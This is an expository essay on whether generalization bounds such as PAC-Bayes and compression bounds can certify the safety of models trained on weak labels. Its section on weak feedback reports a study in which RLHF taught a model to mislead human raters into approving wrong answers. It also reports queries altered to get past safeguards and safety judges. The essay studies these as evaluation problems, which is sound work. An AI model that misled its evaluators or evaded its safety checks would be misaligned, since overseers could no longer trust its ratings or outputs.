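# Can generalization bounds give usable safety guarantees for models trained on weak feedback?

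## What a generalization bound states and what a safety guarantee needs

A generalization bound is a theorem that turns a count of mistakes on a finite sample into an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new inputs of the same kind. The limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Statistical learning theory has supplied such bounds since the early 1970s, mostly for models far smaller than today's neural networks. A newer possible use is in AI safety, where developers train large models partly on labels from sources less capable than the model itself and want some assurance about behaviour that nobody has checked. Whether a bound can provide that assurance depends on which quantity it limits and where the labels came from.

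Suppose a company is building an assistant that must refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Having people carefully label a hundred thousand requests would cost too much, so a smaller model, the supervisor, labels each one "refuse" or "answer". The company then trains a larger model, the student, on those labels. The labels are weak feedback, meaning they come from a source less capable than the model learning from them and are sometimes wrong.

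### Risk, confidence and vacuity

Write $D$ for the distribution that requests come from, $x$ for a request, $y$ for the correct decision on it and $h$ for the model. A loss $\ell$ scores each decision, here 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of the model is its expected loss on new requests from $D$:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

For a yes/no loss this is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has $D$. The company can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the $m$ examples it holds:

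$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

A generalization bound connects the two. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \epsilon(m,\delta)$$

The confidence level, $1-\delta$, is the minimum share of repeated samples for which the limit holds, not the share of requests that are safe. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the company drew a fresh sample and recomputed the limit many times, at most one limit in twenty would fall below the true risk.

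The bounds assume that each example is drawn from $D$ independently of the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. It fails in ordinary situations. For example, a thousand requests from ten users contain many near-copies, but the formulas would count each request as a separate piece of evidence.

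A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what was known without data, such as an error rate of at most 100%. A non-vacuous bound can still be too weak for safety work. If 2% of requests are harmful, a model that answers every request has a risk of 2%, so a certified limit of 5% would be non-vacuous but useless as a safety guarantee.

### Writing a safety property as a loss

Before these theorems can apply to "refuses harmful requests", somebody has to write it as a loss. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for safety judges, which are models that check the outputs of other models. They assume a fixed function that marks every prompt–response pair as acceptable or not. The judge's loss is 1 whenever its verdict differs from that mark, and its risk is the average loss over pairs that a particular deployed system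 produces. Using pairs rather than prompts matters because, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges the Judges?*, a plainly harmful query can get a safe refusal, while an indirect one can draw out a harmful answer.

The company's simpler loss, on the decision to refuse or answer, already involves some hidden choices. If only wrongful answers count, a model that refuses everything has zero risk. If wrongful refusals count too, answering a weapons request that should be refused counts the same as refusing a request for a cake recipe. The loss also leaves no room for doubt about the right label. Yang and colleagues label cases as safe, unsafe or disputed, but to use a yes/no loss, the disputed cases must be relabeled as safe or unsafe, or dropped.

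The biggest omission is severity. A rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count as a loss of 1. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses a driving example to show how badly an average loss can rank models when harms are unequal. Two models learn to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards worse. Because hazards are rare, A can have the lower average loss and still be catastrophically worse at driving safely. The paper proposes giving each requirement its own loss, input distribution and acceptable threshold, so that good performance on easy roads cannot offset a collision. That seems right for refusals too, though each requirement then needs its own labelled sample.

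The other option is a graded loss. The theorems below hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so the nerve agent could be assigned a loss of 1 and the rude joke 0.001. But losses are then measured relative to the worst harm, and so is the margin of error.

### Test-set bounds

The easiest bound to compute uses labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing the model. Each fresh example is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "error" with probability $R(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

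$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a yes/no loss there is a sharper route. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution exactly, so one can discard every value of the risk that would make a count as low as the observed $k$ too unlikely. The exact bound is the largest $p$ for which

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(m,p) \le k] \ge \delta$$

Suppose the company pays experts to label 1,000 fresh requests and the student gets 10 wrong. At 95% confidence the square-root term is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000} \approx 0.039$, so Hoeffding's limit is 4.9%. The exact binomial limit from the same data is about 1.7%, because Hoeffding's formula does not account for a count varying less when errors are rare. The binomial formula does not apply to the graded loss above, where a slack of 0.039 equals the loss from thirty-nine rude jokes per request, so the bound cannot rule out small harms.

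Langford's own example has an error rate near the middle of the range, where the choice of formula matters less. A classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's formula gives a true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation gives one between 0.30 and 0.47.

Test-set bounds are hard to improve on as certificates, but labels used for testing can't be used for training. This is a problem when trustworthy labels are scarce, which is why a bound that reuses the training data is desirable.

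### Why training data cost extra

The same formula fails on the data used to train the model. A student that memorised its training requests and guessed on everything else would have zero empirical risk but high true risk. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why the formula fails. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading samples are rare for each fixed model, but it doesn't identify which samples those are. Every training sample could therefore still be misleading for the model trained on it.

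The repair is to demand that the bound hold for all candidate models at once. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, fixed before anyone sees the data. Allow each a failure probability of $\delta/N$, and the chance that any of the $N$ limits fails is at most $\delta$. The bound becomes

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

and it covers whichever candidate training picks. With 1,000 examples and a million candidates, the slack grows from 3.9 to 9.2 percentage points, which is a modest price for so much choice. The shares need not be equal, either. Langford reworks the rain example with 100 training days and a weight of one tenth, assigned in advance to the "no rain" rule. The exact interval widens from 0.30–0.47 to 0.26–0.51. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this accounting from single models to probability distributions over models.

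A large network allows far more than a million candidates. With $p$ parameters stored at 16 bits each, it has $2^{16p}$ possible settings, so $\ln N$ is about $11p$. Nagarajan gives the general form of such penalties as $\sqrt{p/m}$, up to a constant, which makes the bound vacuous once parameters outnumber examples. For an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the 16-bit count gives an upper bound of about 1,350% on the error rate. Bringing the penalty alone down to 100% would take about nine million images.

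### The random-label experiment

There is little hope that a better measure of size would rescue the calculation, even though networks of this kind do well on new images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the same images with random labels. The 1.65-million-parameter network reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

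Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, parameter count and optimizer. A bound that depends only on such properties and holds for every data distribution must also cover the random-label run, where training and test error differed by 90 points. It therefore cannot guarantee a gap smaller than 90 points for the ordinary run, where the actual gap was 14. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of the flexibility of a class of models, is the average degree to which the best model in the class can match random labels on the sample. This is nearly what the random-label run tested, and for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1. Explicit regularization, meaning training techniques that discourage complicated solutions, made little difference. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with it switched on.

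*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, that the networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalize well on natural data. A useful bound therefore has to depend on the particular model that training found, or on how that model behaves on the data. Lamb and colleagues computed such bounds for safety judges fine-tuned on BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompt–response pairs. With a standard add-on of trainable weights, the certified error limit was 100%. When they shrank the add-on to a very short description, the limits fell to between 16.9% and 22.6%. These limits are not vacuous, but they are much higher than a safety team would want.

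### Where weak feedback comes from

So far, $y$ has meant the correct decision, but in the company's training set it is the smaller model's verdict. Weak-to-strong experiments study this setup under controlled conditions by training a large model on a small model's labels. Such labels are only one form of weak feedback.

Human ratings made under time pressure are another source of weak feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after showing them a model's answer and argument. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to earn high ratings, using a reward built for this task. It became hardly more accurate, but people approved its answers more often, and their own error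 rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. For certifying a student, the increase is more worrying than the error rate itself, because a supervisor's error rate measured before training may no longer hold for the outputs of a student trained on its ratings.

RLHF usually scores outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, because asking a person about every output would be too slow. Wen and colleagues distinguish true correctness, the rating a time-limited person gives, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. The prediction inherits the flaws of the human rating and can add its own.

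Learned judges are language models that rate outputs against a written policy, and they make more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they recognise explicit harms such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by at least fourteen to one when its prompt had no worked examples. Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on altered queries and found that no single judge was best at both catching unsafe responses and passing safe ones. Hiding text in an acrostic made all seven catch fewer unsafe responses, so a vote among them would probably not have helped much.

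### Four gaps

A certificate has to bridge four gaps between the company's training data and a claim that its assistant is safe. Generalization bounds were built for one of them, the gap from sample to population. If the examples are independent and the bound includes a penalty for the choice of model, the mathematics is sound, and the open issue is whether the resulting bound is small enough to be useful.

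Another gap lies between the supervisor's labels and the truth. If the smaller model also labels the test requests, the 1.7% computed earlier limits only how often the student disagrees with the smaller model, and a student that copied all of that model's mistakes would have a measured error of zero. Human raters create the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that agreement with held-out ratings cannot reveal a bias that the same raters brought to the training set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) distinguishes a model's true failure rate from the rate an imperfect judge reports, and uses a small calibration set to test the true rate against a chosen threshold.

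Even a correct limit on true error applies only to the average, and safety usually depends on rare failures. If 2% of requests are harmful, a student with a 1.7% error rate could comply with 85% of them and handle everything else perfectly. Over ten million requests, that rate produces 170,000 wrong decisions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes this point about systems that run millions of times, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% score. Certifying a very small error rate takes many examples, and the number has to be calculated separately.

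The last gap is between the sampled inputs and the inputs that arrive in deployment. A certificate covers the distribution its sample was drawn from. Lamb and colleagues say that theirs no longer holds if the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts changes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for regulators, likewise limits them to a defined domain of inputs and relies on a separate runtime check to flag anything outside it. Users who want a harmful answer have a reason to go outside that domain. When Yang and colleagues put plain risky queries to four large models, between 0.93% and 3.35% of the responses were unsafe. The same models gave unsafe responses 11.68% to 30.05% of the time when the queries were altered to get past their safeguards.

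## PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

To certify the student on the same requests that trained it, the company needs a penalty that depends on which model training produced. PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, provide one. The penalty grows with how far training has moved from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data. "PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

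### The theorem and its proof

The starting point is a probability distribution $P$ over models, called the prior. After training, the company picks a second distribution $Q$, the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but here the prior need not express anyone's beliefs, and $Q$ can be any distribution at all. Bazinet and colleagues give McAllester's bound in a form that Maurer later tightened. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ examples, every $Q$ satisfies

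$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The left side is the average risk of a model drawn at random from $Q$, and the first term on the right is the average error of such models on the training sample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

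is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $Q$ concentrates on models to which $P$ gave little weight. The last logarithm pays for the confidence level and is nearly always small.

The earlier count of candidates is a special case. If $P$ spreads its weight evenly over a million models and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the KL is $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$, the same value as before. An uneven prior gives some models a smaller KL than others, and one that favours models with short descriptions leads to compression bounds. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

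The proof is short. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, list the steps that many PAC-Bayes proofs share. For each model, let $g(h) = 2m\,(R(h)-\hat R(h))^2$, a scaled version of the squared gap between true and measured error. A standard inequality called change of measure holds for every $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[g(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{g(h)}\big]$$

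The change-of-measure inequality replaces an average over $Q$, which depends on the data in complicated ways, with an average over $P$. For any model $h$ fixed in advance, the average of $e^{g(h)}$ over possible samples is at most $2\sqrt{m}$. The same bound holds after averaging over $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the sample.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the last term above is at most $\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)$. The square of an average gap is at most the average of the squared gaps (a case of Jensen's inequality), so dividing by $2m$ and taking the square root gives the theorem. The proof uses Markov's inequality only once, on a quantity that does not involve $Q$, so the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously. The company may therefore use the training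 data to search for the $Q$ with the smallest bound.

### What the penalty costs

With $m = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence term is about 9.2. A KL of 5 then gives a penalty of 0.011, or about one percentage point. A KL of 5,000 gives 0.20, which is non-vacuous but far too large for safety work. A KL of 200,000 gives 1.29, so the bound is vacuous whatever the training error. Reducing the penalty for a KL of 5,000 to one percentage point would require about 25 million examples.

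For errors near zero there is a sharper version, much as the binomial formula improved on Hoeffding's. Write $\hat R_Q$ and $R_Q$ for the two averages over $Q$. The sharper theorem is

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_Q\|R_Q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A computer then finds the largest $R_Q$ that satisfies the inequality. The published certificates below come from this form.

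### Randomized networks

A network's weights are real numbers, so a smooth prior gives any exact setting of them probability zero. A posterior that puts all its probability on the trained network would therefore have infinite KL divergence from the prior. The usual solution is to certify a randomized network instead, which draws new weights from $Q$ for each input.

In most of this work both distributions are Gaussian (bell curves), with a separate mean and variance for each weight. The total KL is then a sum over weights. A weight with prior mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, contributes

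$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1\right)$$

If a weight's posterior has the same mean as its prior but a tenth of the standard deviation, that weight adds about 1.8 to the KL, and 471,000 such weights add about 850,000. If the weight can keep all of the prior's noise, it adds nothing. So the KL is small when most weights can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions, and adding noise lowers the KL but also reduces accuracy somewhat.

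Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. A network in such a region, called a flat minimum, should tolerate noise in its weights. If flat minima exist and lie close enough to the prior, they can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound.

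A randomized assistant might refuse a harmful request on one draw of the weights and answer it on the next, so a user could resubmit the request until the assistant answered. Fixing the weights at their means removes this problem, but the certificate doesn't carry over to the fixed network. For yes/no decisions, a majority vote over draws from $Q$ has an error rate at most twice the certified average, because at least half of the draws are wrong whenever the vote is wrong. A 16% certificate therefore gives a bound of 32% on the vote's error rate.

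### The first certificates for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images, until training accuracy was nearly perfect. They then used gradient descent to minimise an upper estimate of the PAC-Bayes bound, adjusting each weight's mean and noise level. They centred the prior on the network's random initialization rather than zero, so that the KL term penalised only movement during training.

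The smaller network with one hidden layer had 471,000 weights and misclassified 1.8% of test images. Adding noise raised its training error from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the randomized version misclassified 3.4% of test images. The KL was 5,144, and the certified limit on the error was 16.1%. The square-root form of the bound would have given about 24% from the same numbers. A network with 2.4 million weights had a KL of 8,558 and a limit of 22.3%, so the limit grew far more slowly than the number of weights.

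They also ran the random-label test, training a network of the same design on coin-flip labels. It ended with a KL of 201,131 and a vacuous bound. This KL was about 39 times that of the network trained on true labels, though both networks had the same number of parameters. The result was real progress in explaining why the true-label network generalized, but its bound was a poor certificate, because an ordinary bound from held-out images came to about 3%.

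### Learning the prior from data

Most of the remaining KL came from the prior. A prior chosen without data is, in the words of *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020), a "wild guess" about where training will end up. But the theorem only requires that the prior be independent of the examples that evaluate the bound. So one can split the sample, train the prior on the first part, and compute the bound on the $m_2$ examples in the second. The formula in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) is the sharper theorem above with the new prior $P_1$ in place of $P$ and $m_2$ in place of $m$:

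$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_{Q,2}\|R_Q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)+\ln(2\sqrt{m_2}/\delta)}{m_2}$$

Here $\hat R_{Q,2}$ is the error on the second part only. The posterior can still learn from both parts.

Alternatively, the prior can use every example if its dependence on any one of them is limited. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves a bound for priors that are differentially private, with an added term to account for reusing the data. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with the simpler data split on MNIST, using the same architecture, and the split worked much better. The tightest privacy-based certificate was 21%, for a network with 12% test error, while the split gave a certificate of 2.8% for a network with 2.0% test error.

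Their training objectives also came from bounds that are tighter at low error rates. The table lists some of their results, for all ten digits or for CIFAR-10, beside the 2017 ones. All of these results hold with 96.5% confidence.

| Work and task | Prior | KL per example | Test error, randomized network | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | random initialization | 0.094 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
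| Dziugaite and Roy, random labels | random initialization | 3.7 | 50.3% | vacuous |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST | random initialization | 0.104 | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST | trained on 50% of the data | 0.0001 | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | trained on 70% of the data | 0.0003 | 14.75% | 16.67% |

The two ten-digit rows use the same convolutional architecture, a standard design for images. Learning the prior cut the limit from about 22% to under 2%. The CIFAR-10 network has 15 layers and about 13 million parameters. The randomized version has twice as many parameters because each weight also needs a noise level.

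### Is this just a test-set bound?

The KL values in the last two rows are small because almost all the learning happened before the PAC-Bayes step. On MNIST, the prior's mean network already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final randomized network. On CIFAR-10, it had a test error of 14.90%, against 14.75% for the final network. The remaining examples served mainly to measure the result, which a test-set bound does more simply. If the prior's mean network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 14.9% of the 15,000 remaining images, the exact binomial upper limit on its error rate at the same confidence would be about 15.4%, and this limit would apply to an ordinary network with no noise in its weights.

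Foong and colleagues studied this comparison on samples of about 30 examples, which should favour PAC-Bayes most because holding out any data for testing hurts the model substantially. They generated simple classification problems with a single input variable and trained a system across 80,000 of them to find the best prior, posterior and form of bound. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any test-set bound based on the Chernoff inequality. That test-set bound has the same form as the sharper theorem, but without the KL term and the $2\sqrt{m}$. The tightest certificate, however, came from the exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing.

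They also proved that part of this disadvantage comes from the usual proof. When the posterior equals the prior, the general theorem behind most of these bounds can at best match the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial one. If a model makes one error on 18 held-out examples, the binomial limit on its error rate at 90% confidence is 20%, and the Chernoff limit is 24%. The sharper PAC-Bayes formula gives 35%, even with a KL of zero. The difference nearly disappears on large samples, but a safety team is likely to have few labels it trusts.

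*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) defends training the prior on part of the sample. The PAC-Bayes posterior can still learn from all the examples, whereas those held back for an ordinary test set contribute nothing to the model. A held-out score also cannot explain why a model generalizes, while a small KL divergence between posterior and prior shows that the extra data barely changed what the model had learned, which is a kind of stability. And a prior trained on part of the sample can do better than even the best fixed prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, because the posterior depends on the particular sample and a fixed prior cannot.

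Explanation matters to theorists, but the company only wants a certificate. For the company, the case for PAC-Bayes rests on learning from more data, and the evidence is mixed. In the small-sample experiments, with 40% of the data in the first part, the PAC-Bayes models had roughly half the true risk of the test-set models, but weaker certificates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 9-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior trained on half the data. One objective left the prior's 25% test error almost unchanged and gave a certificate of 29%. Another reduced the test error to 23%, but the certificate rose to 37%. The company could well prefer the more accurate model, but it would have to accept a weaker certificate.

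### Where the bounds stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tightened PAC-Bayes bounds, but they remain weaker than held-out testing. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived tighter explicit formulas and a way to train directly on the bound, even for the plain error rate, which gradient methods cannot normally handle. They describe their CIFAR-10 results as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on that dataset, which seems to conflict with the 16.67% in the table, a result from five years earlier. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still rates the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. The PAC-Bayes bounds for safety judges described earlier are consistent with that assessment.

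Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the KL altogether in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They certify an unmodified network through its last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer. They classify each held-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in that layer, then add allowances for how often this simple classifier differs from the network and for how much the network changes when they train it on all the data. The resulting limit on the error rate was 12.4% for a standard network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 44.6% for one trained on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When they took the layer from a large image model trained on other data and froze it, the limit for the nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 was 1.4%.

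These figures are lower than the PAC-Bayes ones, partly because the networks are better. But they come from held-out examples, so they also support the objection above. Göring and colleagues found that noise in the weights disturbs the final linear layer much more than the representation beneath it, which may be why noise-based certificates lose so much accuracy. PAC-Bayes is still useful even for unmodified networks, since Bazinet and colleagues use PAC-Bayes models as surrogates for larger models.

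### Two limits on tightness

Perhaps better mathematics would produce a tight bound from the training data alone. Two theoretical results suggest that this hope has limits.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that test error fell as they added training data in one set of MNIST experiments, but several published bounds based on the size of the weights rose. They attributed this mismatch to the bounds' reliance on uniform convergence, the requirement that measured and true error be close for all candidate models at once. They proved that this requirement can fail badly even if the only candidates are models that training actually produces, all with tiny test error.

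The example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent learns the right direction from the informative coordinates, but also adds the noise from every training input to the weights. On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise coordinates contribute almost nothing, because the new input's noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so the classifier is almost always right.

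If we flip the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the stored noise contributes about 32 against the correct label, far more than the 4 in its favor. The classifier then gets every example wrong. The flipped dataset is as likely to be drawn as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound cannot exclude a different bad dataset for each model, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100%. The paper reports the same effect in a trained neural network with 100,000 hidden units and shows that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these settings.

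This does not contradict the certificates above, because deleting the stored noise gives a classifier that is just as good and has an excellent bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that successful certificates for compressed or randomized networks work by suppressing a component of this kind. If so, the certificates depend on the compression or randomization. They leave open whether explicit regularization during training would help, and their argument does not apply to truly one-sided bounds or to test-set bounds.

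The other result, proved by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, is that no generalization measure of any kind can be tight for every training method and every data distribution if the model is flexible enough to fit far more labellings than the training sample can distinguish. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, and some unexpectedly failed to predict generalization.

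A formula that uses only the training sample and the trained network can't estimate the error rate accurately in every case. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of a fixed set of images, and after training on half of them it fits that half perfectly. Its error rate over the whole set is zero if the true labels of the other half match its answers, but about 25% if those labels were assigned by coin flips. The training sample and the network are identical in both cases, so the formula must give the same estimate, which will be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

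Making a bound depend on the training algorithm helps, but only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for some rich families of functions, an algorithm that learns the family well cannot have an error rate that is easy to estimate for every distribution. In one of their examples, with 11 classes, the algorithm either finds the correct function exactly or is wrong on about 91% of inputs, and guessing which has happened is little more accurate than tossing a coin.

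Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret their theorems differently. The theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for any particular network, and the company needs only one good bound, for one student on one stream of requests. But the theorems do limit where that bound can come from. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that bounds for such flexible models should come with an explicit assumption about the data distribution or about what the algorithm cannot learn. Such assumptions may be reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks, but they are harder to defend for requests from people trying to get past a refusal. For those requests, the company would do better to hold back some labelled examples for testing.

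## Compression bounds for language models

The PAC-Bayes certificates above mostly cover networks with noise in their weights, which few companies would deploy. Compression bounds instead certify one fixed model. Their penalty depends on the model's description length, the number of bits needed to write the model in a code chosen in advance. This approach produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Researchers have since extended it to models trained by reinforcement learning, which are close to what the company wants to certify.

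### From bits to a bound

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a code before anyone sees the data. The code gives each model it can describe its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a description ends. Write $C(h)$ for the length of model $h$'s string. Kraft's inequality, a basic result in coding theory, states that the values $2^{-C(h)}$ then add up to at most 1 over all models. They can therefore serve as prior weights:

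$$P(h) = 2^{-C(h)}$$

A model with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves it. The rest is the accounting used earlier for a million candidates, with unequal shares. Allow each model a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-C(h)}$, and the chance that any limit fails is at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for every describable model at once,

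$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This is essentially the PAC-Bayes theorem with all the posterior's weight on one model. Published versions often add $2\ln C(h)$ under the root to account for marking where the string ends. They also tend to start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. This length can't be computed in general, but any compressed file from which the receiver can rebuild the model gives an upper limit on it.

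Leaving the small terms aside, keeping the penalty to ten percentage points requires about 35 examples for each bit, and keeping it to one point requires about 3,500. The same arithmetic explains why the bound doesn't give a false guarantee when labels are random. A network that memorised coin-flip labels would need about one bit per label, because coin flips do not compress. Its penalty would be about 59 points, so the bound on its error would be worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

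### What counts toward the description

The bound covers all describable models at once, so it holds however the company found the model it certifies. The company could train a thousand models, discard 999 and certify the remaining one, and the penalty would depend only on that model's final description. That description must include any choice the receiver needs to know to rebuild the model. When Lamb and colleagues pick the best of five precision settings for a safety judge, for example, they add three bits to record which one they picked.

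*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that use one validation set to guide their machine-learning research. If the final model depends on the validation data only through a message from a finite list fixed in advance, there can be no more possible final models than messages. The penalty then depends on the number of messages on the list, however many experiments the agent ran.

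The description can also leave out anything the receiver already has. In fine-tuning, the receiver has the base model, so the description only has to cover the change. One of the adapters that Lamb and colleagues consider for Llama Guard 3, a safety judge with eight billion parameters, has a single trainable number for each of 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. A separate scaling factor for every layer would add 512 bits, so Lamb and colleagues use one shared 16-bit factor. The total is 80 bits, the size of ten characters of text.

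The base model isn't counted in the compressed size and is in effect part of the prior, so it must not have been trained on the examples used for the certificate. This condition is hard to check for public benchmarks, because their contents often end up in later models' training data.

### Bounds for pretrained language models

A language model trained from scratch has no base model that the description can leave out, so the description must cover everything the model learned. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses such a description for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI architecture with 124 million parameters. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's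 roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

That loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true next token a probability close to zero, and Hoeffding's inequality needs a limit. Lotfi and colleagues solved this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens:

$$p_h(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

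With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits. A larger $\alpha$ lowers this maximum but makes the predictions less accurate, so $\alpha$ was set to the value that gave the best bound, and that value was counted as part of the description. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so each document was treated as one example.

The remaining problem was the size of the model's description. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries than the original. SubLoRA uses a fixed random projection to compute all those entries from a shorter list of numbers. The receiver can regenerate the projection and the network's starting weights from a random seed, so the description needs little more than the list, stored at low precision.

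The resulting limit was 12.12 bits per token. The limit on the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The ordinary GPT-2 small, compressed only after training, had a vacuous limit of 70.76 bits per token, but it was a far better model. Its loss on validation text was 4.35 bits per token, compared with 10.53 for the model with the non-vacuous limit, which often wrote ungrammatical sentences and was too poor to be useful.

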